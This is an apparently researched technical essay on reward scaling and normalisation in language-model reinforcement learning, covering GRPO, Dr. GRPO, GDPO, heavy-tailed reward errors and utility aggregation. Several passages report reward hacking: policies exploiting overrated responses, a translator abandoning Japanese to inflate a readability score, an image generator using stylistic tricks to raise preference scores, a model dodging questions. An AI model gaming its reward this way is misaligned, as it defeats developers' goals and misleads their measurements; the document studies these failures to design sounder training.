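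Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the value network, which predicts very large rewards poorly. They prove that with rewards between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, this limit is a million, so the theorem explains little. Their experiments are better evidence. Under PPO, training Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on raw scores eventually collapsed, while training with Preference As Reward stayed stable. Preference As Reward had a smaller effect under GRPO, which has no value network. With Qwen3-4B-Base, training didn't collapse with either reward, and under GRPO raw scores led to a slightly higher final win rate than Preference As Reward (84% against 81%).

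Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer as training continues. A developer who could reliably stop training at the right moment would gain much less from it.

### How far to flatten

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) argues that the best reward shape is a threshold, with one reward for every response above it and a lower reward for every response below. A threshold can be best when rewards have to stay within a fixed range. Raising the reward of one response makes the trained model give it more often, which improves average quality if and only if that response is better than the current average. So every response above the average should get the highest reward allowed, and every response below it the lowest. But with a hard threshold, a tiny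 change in score can flip the reward, so the paper softens the threshold into a sigmoid.

A flatter scale also reduces reward variance, which can slow training. *SHIFT* (2026), a study of video generation, applied a sigmoid to scores that were often very high or very low. Almost all the rewards ended up close to 0 or 1, so the advantages within each group nearly vanished and training stalled. The researchers went back to raw scores and limited the size of the advantages instead. Preference As Reward mostly avoids this problem at the start of training, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so its scores lie where the sigmoid is steepest.

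Changing the shape can amount to changing the goal. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) works this out for a network that estimates the probability D that a response came from a target distribution π_target and not from the language model. If the estimate is perfect, D/(1 − D) equals π_target/π. With log(D/(1 − D)) as the reward, the average reward is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{target}}),$$

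so training minimises a KL divergence. If the reward is D itself, every response keeps its rank, but training minimises a different measure of distance, called the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. Two other increasing functions of D give two more measures. All four are smallest when the model matches the target exactly, but a model that can't match it may end up in a different place under each.

### Utility curves from economics

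Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, build a reward on this idea. They start from the Inada conditions, under which an extra slice of bread is worth an enormous amount to a starving person and almost nothing to someone with an endless supply. In the version they chose, a score r becomes

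$$\begin{cases}\ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau,\\ k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau,\end{cases}$$

where τ is the score that counts as good enough and k sets the penalty for falling short. With k = 2, this gives the last row of the table of transforms. The slope below τ is 2, not infinite, so the curve follows the Inada conditions only loosely.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. The transformation applied a logarithm to high scores and a double penalty to low ones. A language model compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. With the double penalty but a straight line instead of the logarithm, it won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. With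 the logarithm but no extra penalty, it won 88% on harmlessness but only 7% on helpfulness, because the model dodged questions. The penalty for low scores therefore seems to matter more than the logarithm for high scores.

The results are too erratic to settle the question. In one series of runs that transformed the helpfulness score instead, the win rate on helpfulness was 41% at k = 1, 15% at k = 2 and 59% at k = 3.

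### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the language model close to responses that the reward model can score reliably. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty can fail if the scores have heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

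Suppose the reference model's scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Another policy behaves the same way 99% of the time, but in the remaining 1% it gives only responses that score over 1,000. This adds roughly 10 or more to the average score. The KL divergence is

$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 0.15.$$

A third policy gives responses that score over 100,000 once in 10,000 times. This also adds at least about 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.002. A policy can reach any average score at any divergence above zero by going further into the tail. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the same two changes each require a divergence of about 10, so aiming for rare extreme scores doesn't reduce the divergence needed.

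The formula for the best policy also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because it divides by the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and that average is infinite for every β.

Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an error. If only the error has a heavy tail, a policy can get a very high average score from rare responses that the reward model badly overrates, while its average quality stays at the level of the reference model. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality has no upper limit.

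Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched one of the models for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the language model they tested, but its average score would rise by only about 0.02. A more thorough search might still find worse cases.

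Light tails don't protect against ordinary reward hacking, as the collapse of Fu and colleagues' models shows. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that the true quality of a language model's responses falls when it trains too hard against a small reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the reward model's errors are not independent of quality, so the responses it overrates most also tend to be bad.

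Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case only if the developer squashes each score before averaging. If training squashes only the average, a policy can still approach the upper limit through a few greatly overrated responses. Another solution is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which makes a response's probability grow as a power of its reward instead of exponentially. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the average reward if the reward's tail shrinks faster than any power of the score, which the tail in the 1/x³ example does not.

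### What a bounded reward gives up

Extreme values sometimes reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which a few huge gains and losses can decide the overall result. If the developer squashes profits into a fixed range, the agent gets almost the same reward whether it loses a million dollars or a hundred million.

In language models, squashing can discard the strength of preference that Whitfill and Slocum wanted to measure. Suppose one response scores 1 point above the reference and another scores 6 points above it, and both gaps are accurate. The second improvement is six times as large, but under Preference As Reward the gains are 0.23 and 0.50, a ratio of about 2.2.

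The sigmoid also shrinks the gaps between low scores. Improving a response from 4 below the reference to 2 below it raises the reward by 0.10, the same as improving one from 2 above to 4 above. If a low score means a dangerous error in a medical answer, the developer probably wants to keep those gaps large. The log-sigmoid does this, raising the reward by 1.89 for the first improvement and 0.11 for the second, but the reward then has no lower limit, so a few very low scores can dominate the average.

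## Can reward sizes be compared from one prompt to another?

Keeping the gap between a safe and a dangerous medical answer large does little good if training then shrinks it to the size of every other gap. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this. If the model's responses to one prompt have a mean reward of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a response with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

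$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two of four answers to a medical question contain a dangerous error and earn a reward of 0, while the other two earn 100. On a second prompt, two clumsy answers earn 0 and two polished ones earn 0.2.

| | Medical prompt | Style prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 |
| After subtracting the group's mean | −50, −50, 50, 50 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
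| After also dividing by the group's standard deviation | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| After dividing by one standard deviation for both groups | −1.41, −1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | −0.003, −0.003, 0.003, 0.003 |

With GRPO, the two prompts have identical advantages. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one medical correction worth 100 outweighs two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. GRPO would give each of the three prompts the same weight, so style would count twice as much as medicine.

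Subtracting the mean removes only the prompt's zero point, which human comparisons leave arbitrary. Dividing by each group's standard deviation removes any information about whether one prompt matters more than another. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) notes that GRPO's advantages don't change if we replace each reward r by ar + b, where a is positive. Each group can have its own a, whereas preferences over whole models stay the same only if a is the same for all prompts. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch, as in the last row, would remove the arbitrary unit but keep the ratio of 500 between the prompts.

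Even subtracting the mean is safe only if a response's reward doesn't depend on the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards for variety, which break this condition. Suppose a group contains two responses of quality 0.8, and the developer triples both rewards if the responses differ. Both earn 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are the same. Either way, each reward equals the mean, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about variety. Gao and colleagues trained a model to match the spread of human answers to opinion questions, with two responses per question. GRPO raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while a method that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's rewards lowered it to 0.08.

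### Right-or-wrong rewards

In mathematics and code, a right answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so rewards start on the same scale for every prompt. The division still gives some prompts more weight than others.

Let p be the model's success rate on a question. Without the division, the average update points along ∇p, the direction in which p rises fastest. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops the division, so its objective is the average of p over all questions. It also drops an adjustment for response length.

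In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big),$$

because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore climbs the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a result that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

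GRPO weights a small gain in a question's success rate p by the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Suppose an update could raise the success rate on one question from 50% to 55%, or on another from 1% to 3%. Dr. GRPO's objective increases more with the first change, which adds 5 percentage points rather than 2, while GRPO's increases more with the second, which adds 0.148 to 2·arcsin(√p) rather than 0.100.

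No fixed set of rewards for right and wrong answers would express the same preferences as GRPO's objective. When a developer averages rewards, an extra percentage point of accuracy on a given question always has the same value, but under GRPO its value depends on how often the model already answers that question correctly. Both objectives have the same best policy if the model can learn to answer every question. Their best policies can differ when improving on one question lowers accuracy on another.

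Even with a weight of 10, the hardest questions can get smaller updates than easier ones. If a policy's only parameter for a question is the log-odds of success, ∇p is p(1 − p), which is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. After the division, the update is still 5 times as large at p = 0.5.

### Small groups limit the effect

Developers often sample only eight responses per question. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the question has no effect on the update. When each response has a 1% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 92% of the time.

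Bay and Yearick derive an exact formula for a group of any size. If k of G responses are correct, GRPO's update for the question is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big),$$

where s̄₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability for correct responses and s̄₋ is the average for wrong ones. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. To find the average weight on a gain in success rate, we can average this factor over all possible groups and divide by p(1 − p).

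| Success rate | Very large groups | Groups of 8 | Groups of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

For a group of G responses, the weight never exceeds √(G − 1), which is about 2.65 for groups of eight. With only two responses per question, all questions have the same weight, so the bias towards very hard and very easy questions disappears.

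Bay and Yearick found the same pattern in Big-Math, a set of 215,608 real mathematics problems for which the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter model are known. For very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total size of the updates under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

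The simulation gave each of 6,000 questions its own one-parameter policy. By the end, the average success rate on the quarter of questions that started out hardest was 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Some of this gap may reflect faster learning overall, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that is never above 0.5, which at least doubles every update at the same learning rate.

Some developers replace any group whose responses are all right or all wrong, as DAPO, another variant of GRPO, does. Resampling the same question until a group of eight contains both right and wrong responses raises the weight at p = 0.01 from 2.6 to about 34. DAPO learned fastest in the simulation but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

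### Noise on prompts with small gaps

A reward model's scores vary more on some prompts than on others, and some of the variation is error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each score as true quality plus noise with variance τ². If the noise is independent of quality, the variance of the scores is the variance of true quality plus τ².

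Suppose the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts. On the first, the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 1, so noise accounts for 1% of the variance of the scores. On the second, the responses are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and noise accounts for 96%. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, advantages on the second prompt would be about a tenth as large as on the first. GRPO does divide by it, which makes advantages equally large on both prompts, although those on the second are nearly all noise.

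Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a lower bound on the error in GRPO's update for a prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2.$$

Here ĝ is the update estimated from G responses, g is the exact update and Var(r) is the variance of the rewards. The ratio τ²/Var(r) is 0.01 on the first prompt and 0.96 on the second, so if the last factor is the same, the lower bound is almost 100 times as high on the second. The division multiplies the second prompt's signal and noise by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The harm comes from adding this noisy update to the updates from other prompts at full size.

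Li and colleagues tested the division by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. NoveltyBench, in the last row, counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same request.

| Measure | GRPO | GRPO without the division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
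| Different answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Dropping the division improved all three measures, but the gain in variety was small compared with the amount lost in training. Before training, the model gave 5.28 different answers. When the researchers also multiplied quality by a score for variety, dropping the division raised the number of different answers from 3.35 to 5.49. With right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, the division made little difference.

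These results support the noise explanation but don't isolate it, because removing the division also changes the typical size of the advantages relative to the KL penalty. A comparison run that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch would have controlled for this.

*RAGEN-2* trained language models to act over several turns, for example in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The success rate reached 21.1% when each update used only the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance, and 11.0% when it used the quarter with the lowest. Prompts with small differences in reward were therefore less useful for training, which is a reason not to enlarge their advantages.

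But Dr. GRPO, which doesn't enlarge them, did worse than GRPO on average over four tasks, at 55.8% against 67.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, where Dr. GRPO reached 23.2% and GRPO 70.9%. The two were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. Dr. GRPO also treats length differently, so the lack of division may not be what caused the FrozenLake result.

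High variance does not always mean that a prompt is useful, either. Wang and colleagues trained mainly on high-variance prompts while making FrozenLake more random. The advantage over using all prompts disappeared at 80% randomness and above, because luck then accounted for much of the variation in reward.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Right-or-wrong rewards can be noisy too. Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and flipped 10% of the checker's verdicts at random. In two runs, training kept 91% and 106% of the improvement achieved with correct verdicts. Using the same faulty checker to pick the best of 32 answers kept only 57% of the possible gain.

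Hou explains the robustness of training partly by the division. If a share ε of verdicts flips, the expected reward of an answer whose true reward is η becomes

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\eta+\varepsilon.$$

This is an affine change, and affine changes don't affect GRPO's advantages. But the formula describes the average reward, while GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the actual rewards, and random flips increase that standard deviation on hard questions.

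Suppose ε = 0.1 and the groups are large. The expected reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8 on every question. At p = 0.5, the standard deviation stays at 0.5, so the weight falls from 2 to 1.6. At p = 0.01, the checker marks 10.8% of answers correct, the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.31, and the weight falls from 10 to 2.6. The errors remove most of the extra weight on hard questions.

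Checker errors also create misleading updates on questions the model never solves. If the checker wrongly accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO, compared with 0.875 without dividing by the group's standard deviation. These errors favour different wrong answers each time, so their effects partly cancel over many updates, which is probably another reason why training still worked despite them.

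### A defence based on curvature

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend the division as a way to set the size of each step. In gradient ascent, a safe step size depends on the objective's curvature, which is how quickly its slope changes. A long step can overshoot where the slope changes quickly, so a standard choice is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

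For right-or-wrong rewards, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a question's success rate p is at most a constant times p(1 − p). Within a small region around the current policy, the curvature is at most another constant times √(p(1 − p)), which is the standard deviation of the reward. Dividing by this standard deviation therefore allows longer steps where the success rate curves less. At p = 0.01, the step can be about five times as large as at p = 0.5.

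Under the paper's assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than training without dividing by the standard deviation if the average standard deviation stays below 0.4. This condition is easy to meet, since the largest possible value is 0.5 and the average over one of the paper's training runs was about 0.19.

The defence's assumptions are more restrictive. Each question has one correct answer, the policy has a simple log-linear form, and the program computes each gradient exactly. The gradients for different questions must also be orthogonal, so that a small step that improves the model on one question doesn't affect its performance on the others. Giving a question more weight then changes how fast the model learns it without making the model worse at anything else. The defence therefore assumes there are no trade-offs between prompts, which is where their relative importance would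 matter. When Ge and colleagues measured the gradients in a real model, they were nearly orthogonal at first but became less so as training went on.

In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the division scored about 3 percentage points higher on easier GSM8K questions after 300 iterations than one trained without it, and about 7 points higher on harder ones. It also did better than a model trained with one standard deviation for the whole batch, so the benefit didn't come just from rescaling all the rewards together. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training questions, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable.

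Ge and colleagues also propose a variant that keeps the adaptive steps without changing the relative importance of questions. It selects each question with a probability proportional to its standard deviation, then divides the update by that standard deviation. If one question has half the standard deviation of another, the variant selects it half as often but doubles the step size. The two effects cancel on average, so the variant optimizes the average success rate, as Dr. GRPO does. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, it slightly outperformed the other three versions.

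Hou found little difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. After 80 training steps on GSM8K, Dr. GRPO's accuracy was 52.9% in one run and 54.4% in another, while GRPO's was 52.6% in a single run. Runs of the same method differed by up to 1.8 points, so these results don't show that either method is better. Hou used groups of eight, and at that size the weights in the table above differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

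For right-or-wrong rewards, the division may speed up learning and usually does little harm in small groups. The case for dropping it is stronger with reward-model scores, which can differ in spread by much more than success rates do. But dropping it can't correct errors in the gaps between those scores.

### Giving prompts a common zero

A developer can give the scores for different prompts a common zero by subtracting from each score the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did this before applying the log-sigmoid. If the reference answer is a refusal, a positive score means that the response is better than refusing, on any prompt.

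This subtraction doesn't affect training on its own, but it can if the developer then applies a nonlinear transformation centred on zero or uses zero as the threshold for an acceptable answer.

Even with a common zero, the unit can differ from prompt to prompt. The developer could set both by choosing a bad and an excellent reference answer for each prompt and scoring them 0 and 1, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define the Celsius scale. But going from bad to excellent would then be worth the same on every prompt, so an excellent limerick would count as much as an excellent diagnosis. To give one prompt more weight, someone has to compare the value of improvements on different prompts, for example by putting a price on each.

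### Regret needs no zero point

The zero point causes more trouble when a judge compares unfinished solutions. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) considers multi-step reasoning, where the arbitrary constant can differ at every point in the solution. These constants have the form of potential-based shaping, so they change the reward for a single step but not the best policy. Developers can set these constants by normalising rewards or by giving "I don't know" a reward of zero. Kim and colleagues object that such rules come from outside the preference data.

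One proposal is to explain people's choices by regret instead of reward. The regret of a step is the best return available before the step minus the expected return from taking it and then continuing as the solution's author would. If the best continuation of a half-finished proof is worth 10 and a particular step leads to an expected return of 8, the step's regret is 2. Adding 100 to the value of every continuation from that point changes the values to 110 and 108, but the regret is still 2.

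Regret is still measured in the same units as reward. Without a KL penalty, multiplying all the rewards for one prompt by 500 would multiply its regrets by 500.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the regret of taking action a in state s is

$$-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}-D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)\right],$$

where μ is the policy that wrote the solution and D adds up the discounted KL divergences between μ and the best policy π\* over later steps. Regret is low if the best policy would take the step much more often than the reference model, and if the rest of the solution is close to what the best policy would write. The first term in the brackets, multiplied by β, is the implicit reward in DPO.

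Kim and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On the smaller model, the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 23.9% for DPO and 34.7% for KTO, which is based on psychological research into how people weigh gains and losses. KTO did better on Arena-Hard, with 30.4% compared with 27.1% for the method.

The improvement over DPO more likely comes from the term for later steps than from removing the zero point, because DPO already cancels any constant that two complete responses to the same prompt share. A simpler version, which adds the average log-probability of the rest of the response and doesn't require the author's policy, did almost as well on AlpacaEval, at 35.0%.

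## Can rewards for different goals or people be added?

Developers often give a response several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for readability, and train on the sum. Adding rewards, like comparing prompts, requires an exchange rate. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 50 out of 100 for readability, while response B scores 0.2 and 52. With a weight of 1 on each reward, B has the higher total, 52.2 to 50.9. If the developer measures readability from 0 to 1 instead, A has the higher total, 1.40 to 0.72, although both weights are still 1.

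### The reward that varies more dominates

Giving two rewards the same range doesn't make them equally influential, because training responds to differences between responses. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, illustrate this with two independent rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. Their variances add up to 26, so the standard deviation of the sum is about 5.1. In a large group, the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage is

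$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}},$$

which is 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second. GRPO divides the whole sum by its standard deviation, which leaves the balance between the two rewards unchanged.

If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a response that is 2 standard deviations above average on the first and 1 below average on the second gets 2 − 5 = −3 relative to the average sum, so training makes it less likely. Ichihara and colleagues divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding. The response then gets 2 − 1 = 1, so training makes it more likely, and each reward has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

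One experiment tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. The two scores had similar averages before training, but in the plotted run, readability varied more between responses. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. A language model acting as judge preferred its translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. When each reward was normalised separately, that figure was 68.8%. The readability score was partly at fault, because it gave one English sentence 0.99. Separate normalisation reduced the score's influence but didn't correct this flaw.

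### GDPO

In January 2026, a team at Nvidia proposed a similar method, GDPO, for a related reason. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and a group of two responses, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
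| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response passes one more test or two more, because it divides by a standard deviation that is twice as large in the second case. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so each extra test the better response passes adds 0.71 to its advantage. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, a step the table leaves out, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

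With equal weights, GDPO can't distinguish between three responses that each pass exactly one of the two tests, although Liu and colleagues also claim that it can. Passing one test means failing the other, so each response's two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was trained to call external tools such as search functions. Its correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and its format reward was 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs.

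| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The 0% may result from the difference in scale. When all the responses to a question earn the same correctness reward, GRPO's division makes any difference in format reward as large as a difference in correctness would be. Without the division, that difference stays small compared with the differences in correctness on other questions.

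GDPO's lead over GRPO is modest, and it was even smaller on a model with 3 billion parameters (40.87% accuracy against 39.20%). Some of the lead may come from the final rescaling across the batch, since Liu and colleagues report that training sometimes failed to converge without that step.

Other developers soon adopted GDPO. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used it to train image generators on two rewards, one for how appealing people find an image and one for whether it contains what the prompt asked for. Training a generator on the prompt reward alone raised that reward by 6.8% and lowered the appeal reward by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised them by 10.5% and 3.5%. But GDPO won only 51.3% of direct comparisons with a plain weighted sum. The main tests used 1,000 prompts, so a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

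### Is equal variance a fair exchange rate?

The spread of a reward measures how much the current model's responses differ, not how much the difference matters. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, passing instead of failing adds 1/√(p(1 − p)) to the normalised reward in a large group. If 95% of responses have the right format and 50% have the right answer, a format mistake subtracts 4.6 and a wrong answer subtracts 2. The format mistake is penalised more than twice as heavily only because it has become rare. As with GRPO, the effect is weaker in small groups.

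Some developers reject separate normalisation for this reason. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all the parts of a robot's reward by the same number to preserve their relative sizes. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, criticises GDPO for treating safety as just one of five normalised rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four attempts to use GDPO or variants of it, none of which beat a simpler method that counted secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. It concludes that the first attempt failed because normalising five rewards separately diluted the signal from correctness. At least one of the other runs also had technical faults, so this is weak evidence.

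The best argument for equal variance comes from philosophy. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers how to add up the utilities of different people, or the verdicts of different moral theories when someone is unsure which theory is right. It argues that giving each person or theory the same variance is the most plausible way to give them equal influence. An alternative is the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Amartya Sen objected that other rules look just as fair, such as setting the worst option to 0 and making a person's utilities add up to 1.

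These rules can rank options differently. Suppose there are four options. Ann likes only the first, and Ben likes only the second and third, equally. Under the zero-one rule, the first three options tie at 1. Under the equal-variance rule, the first option scores 2.3 and the second and third score 2.0, because Ann's utilities vary less before rescaling and so are scaled up more.

People may well deserve an equal say, but that is no reason to weight goals such as accuracy and formatting equally. A developer who cares ten times as much about accuracy as about formatting should choose weights that reflect this. Scaling the rewards for different goals to equal variance is a convenient starting point when their original units are arbitrary, but the developer still has to decide how much each goal matters.

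The same article also warns against setting the scale separately for each choice, because this can produce cycles. In a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation makes every difference the same size, so GDPO with equal weights counts how many rewards favour each response. Suppose accuracy ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, readability ranks them B, C, A, and brevity ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two rewards to one. The article's preferred method is to set one scale for all the choices someone might face. A developer could do something similar by measuring each reward's standard deviation once, on a large sample of prompts, and keeping it fixed.

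### Goals that no weights can express

Fixed weights have limits of their own. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards gives that order too. Apart from special cases, this excludes several rules that a designer might want:

- maximise the first reward, and use the second only to break ties;
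- judge each policy by whichever of its rewards is lowest;
- count how many rewards reach a target;
- maximise one reward once another has reached a minimum.

The second rule fails because it can rank a mixture of two policies above both of them. For example, one policy might earn 1 for accuracy and 0 for readability, while another earns 0 and 1. A third policy that follows each of them half the time averages 0.5 on both. The rule ranks the third policy highest because its lowest average reward is 0.5 instead of 0. But under any single reward, the third policy's expected return is the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

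A very large weight only approximates the first rule. With a weight of 1,000 on safety and 1 on helpfulness, giving up 0.0005 of safety to gain 1 of helpfulness still raises the total reward by 0.5.

GDPO doesn't correspond to fixed weights either. With large groups, the effective weight of a gain on a pass-or-fail reward depends on how often the model already passes, as it does under GRPO, so the relative weight of two rewards shifts during training.

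Adjusting the weights can also have surprisingly little effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model clearly exceeded the limit more often only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

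Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%.

This conditional reward doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers rules that rank policies using only their expected return on each reward. Suppose two models are each correct half the time and brief half the time, but the first model's correct answers are all brief and the second's are all too long. The two models have the same average on each reward, so every such rule ranks them equally. The conditional length reward averages 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second, so it is a new reward that no weighting of the original two can reproduce.

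Ban, Hsu and colleagues found a similar advantage in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026). Their image generator had learned to raise its preference score with tricks such as making images photorealistic when the user had asked for another style. In one version, they added a reward for avoiding these tricks. In another, they cancelled any positive preference score when a detector found a trick, and gave no reward for avoiding one. The second version won 63.5% of comparisons with the starting model, and the first won 52.6%, though each result comes from a single training run.

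### Adding up people's utilities

When the rewards represent different people, a developer can't weight them just by personal priorities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave the unit and zero point of each person's utility scale arbitrary. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 for option X and 0 for option Y, while Ben's is 0 for X and 0.6 for Y. X has the higher total, 1 to 0.6. Doubling Ben's utilities would represent his preferences equally well, but Y would then have the higher total, 1.2 to 1. The zero points don't affect the choice as long as the same people exist under every option.

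In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to justify adding utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a finite set of outcomes, with three conditions:

1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
2. So does the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each person.
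3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The theorem is that the overall ranking then follows a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

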